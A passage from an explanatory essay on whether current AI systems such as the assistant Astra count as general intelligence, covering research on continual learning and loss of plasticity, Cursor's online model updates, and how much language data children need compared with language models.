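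Mixing in old examples is the standard remedy, but it takes a lot of computation when the old examples are trillions of tokens. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried a method that needs less. They gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots most relevant to each new fact. The model's score on an older set of questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated the whole network in the usual way.

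Networks that keep learning for a long time can also become worse at learning. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of picture. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% at the end, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. Regularly resetting a few little-used units largely prevented the decline. These were small image-recognition networks, so the result may not apply in the same way to language models.

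Some companies already train models on how people respond to their products. In 2025, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, said that it updated its model for suggesting edits several times a day, based on whether users accepted the suggestions. One updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. This is real learning from experience, with a goal and consequences, but the task is narrow, a single shared model learns from the pooled reactions of many users, and people at the company decide when to release each update.

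General assistants have made less progress in continual learning. Apart from its saved notes, Astra changes only when OpenAI trains a new version. Such a system may still be productive, but continual learning remains one of the clearest differences between these systems and people. Its absence counts heavily against calling them AGI by ARC Prize's definition, and less heavily by definitions that consider only the quality of the work.

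### How much text a child needs

Children learn language from far fewer words than any leading model does. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a childlike amount of language, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At three-quarters of a word per token, Astra's training text is at least 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many.

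This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns far more from its text, including how to translate between dozens of languages and summarise case law, which no 13-year-old can do. The BabyLM results suggest that learning grammar, at least, does not require so much data. In the 2023 competition, the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions. Models seem to need most of the extra text for knowledge and reasoning.

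Children also have sources of information that the word count leaves out. They can see what people are talking about, ask questions and try things for themselves.

A common reply to the comparison is that children inherit abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called pretraining a crude substitute for evolution. On this view, it is unfair to count a model's pretraining but not a child's evolutionary history, and we should compare how quickly each learns something new once it has a working mind. ARC-AGI-3 makes roughly that comparison, and on its games Astra needed less experience than most people.

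However, evolution cannot have given the child nearly as much information as Astra's text contains. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Astra's text, at three bytes per token, takes up at least 30 terabytes, or 40,000 times as much. The genome is also far too small to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections one by one. But it can pass on a good way of learning and useful expectations, such as that objects persist when they are out of sight.

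Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but that people also learn quickly in fields such as mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He took this as a sign that people have a better general method of learning. If he is right, the child's advantage remains even though evolution explains it, and training on more text would not give language models this better method.
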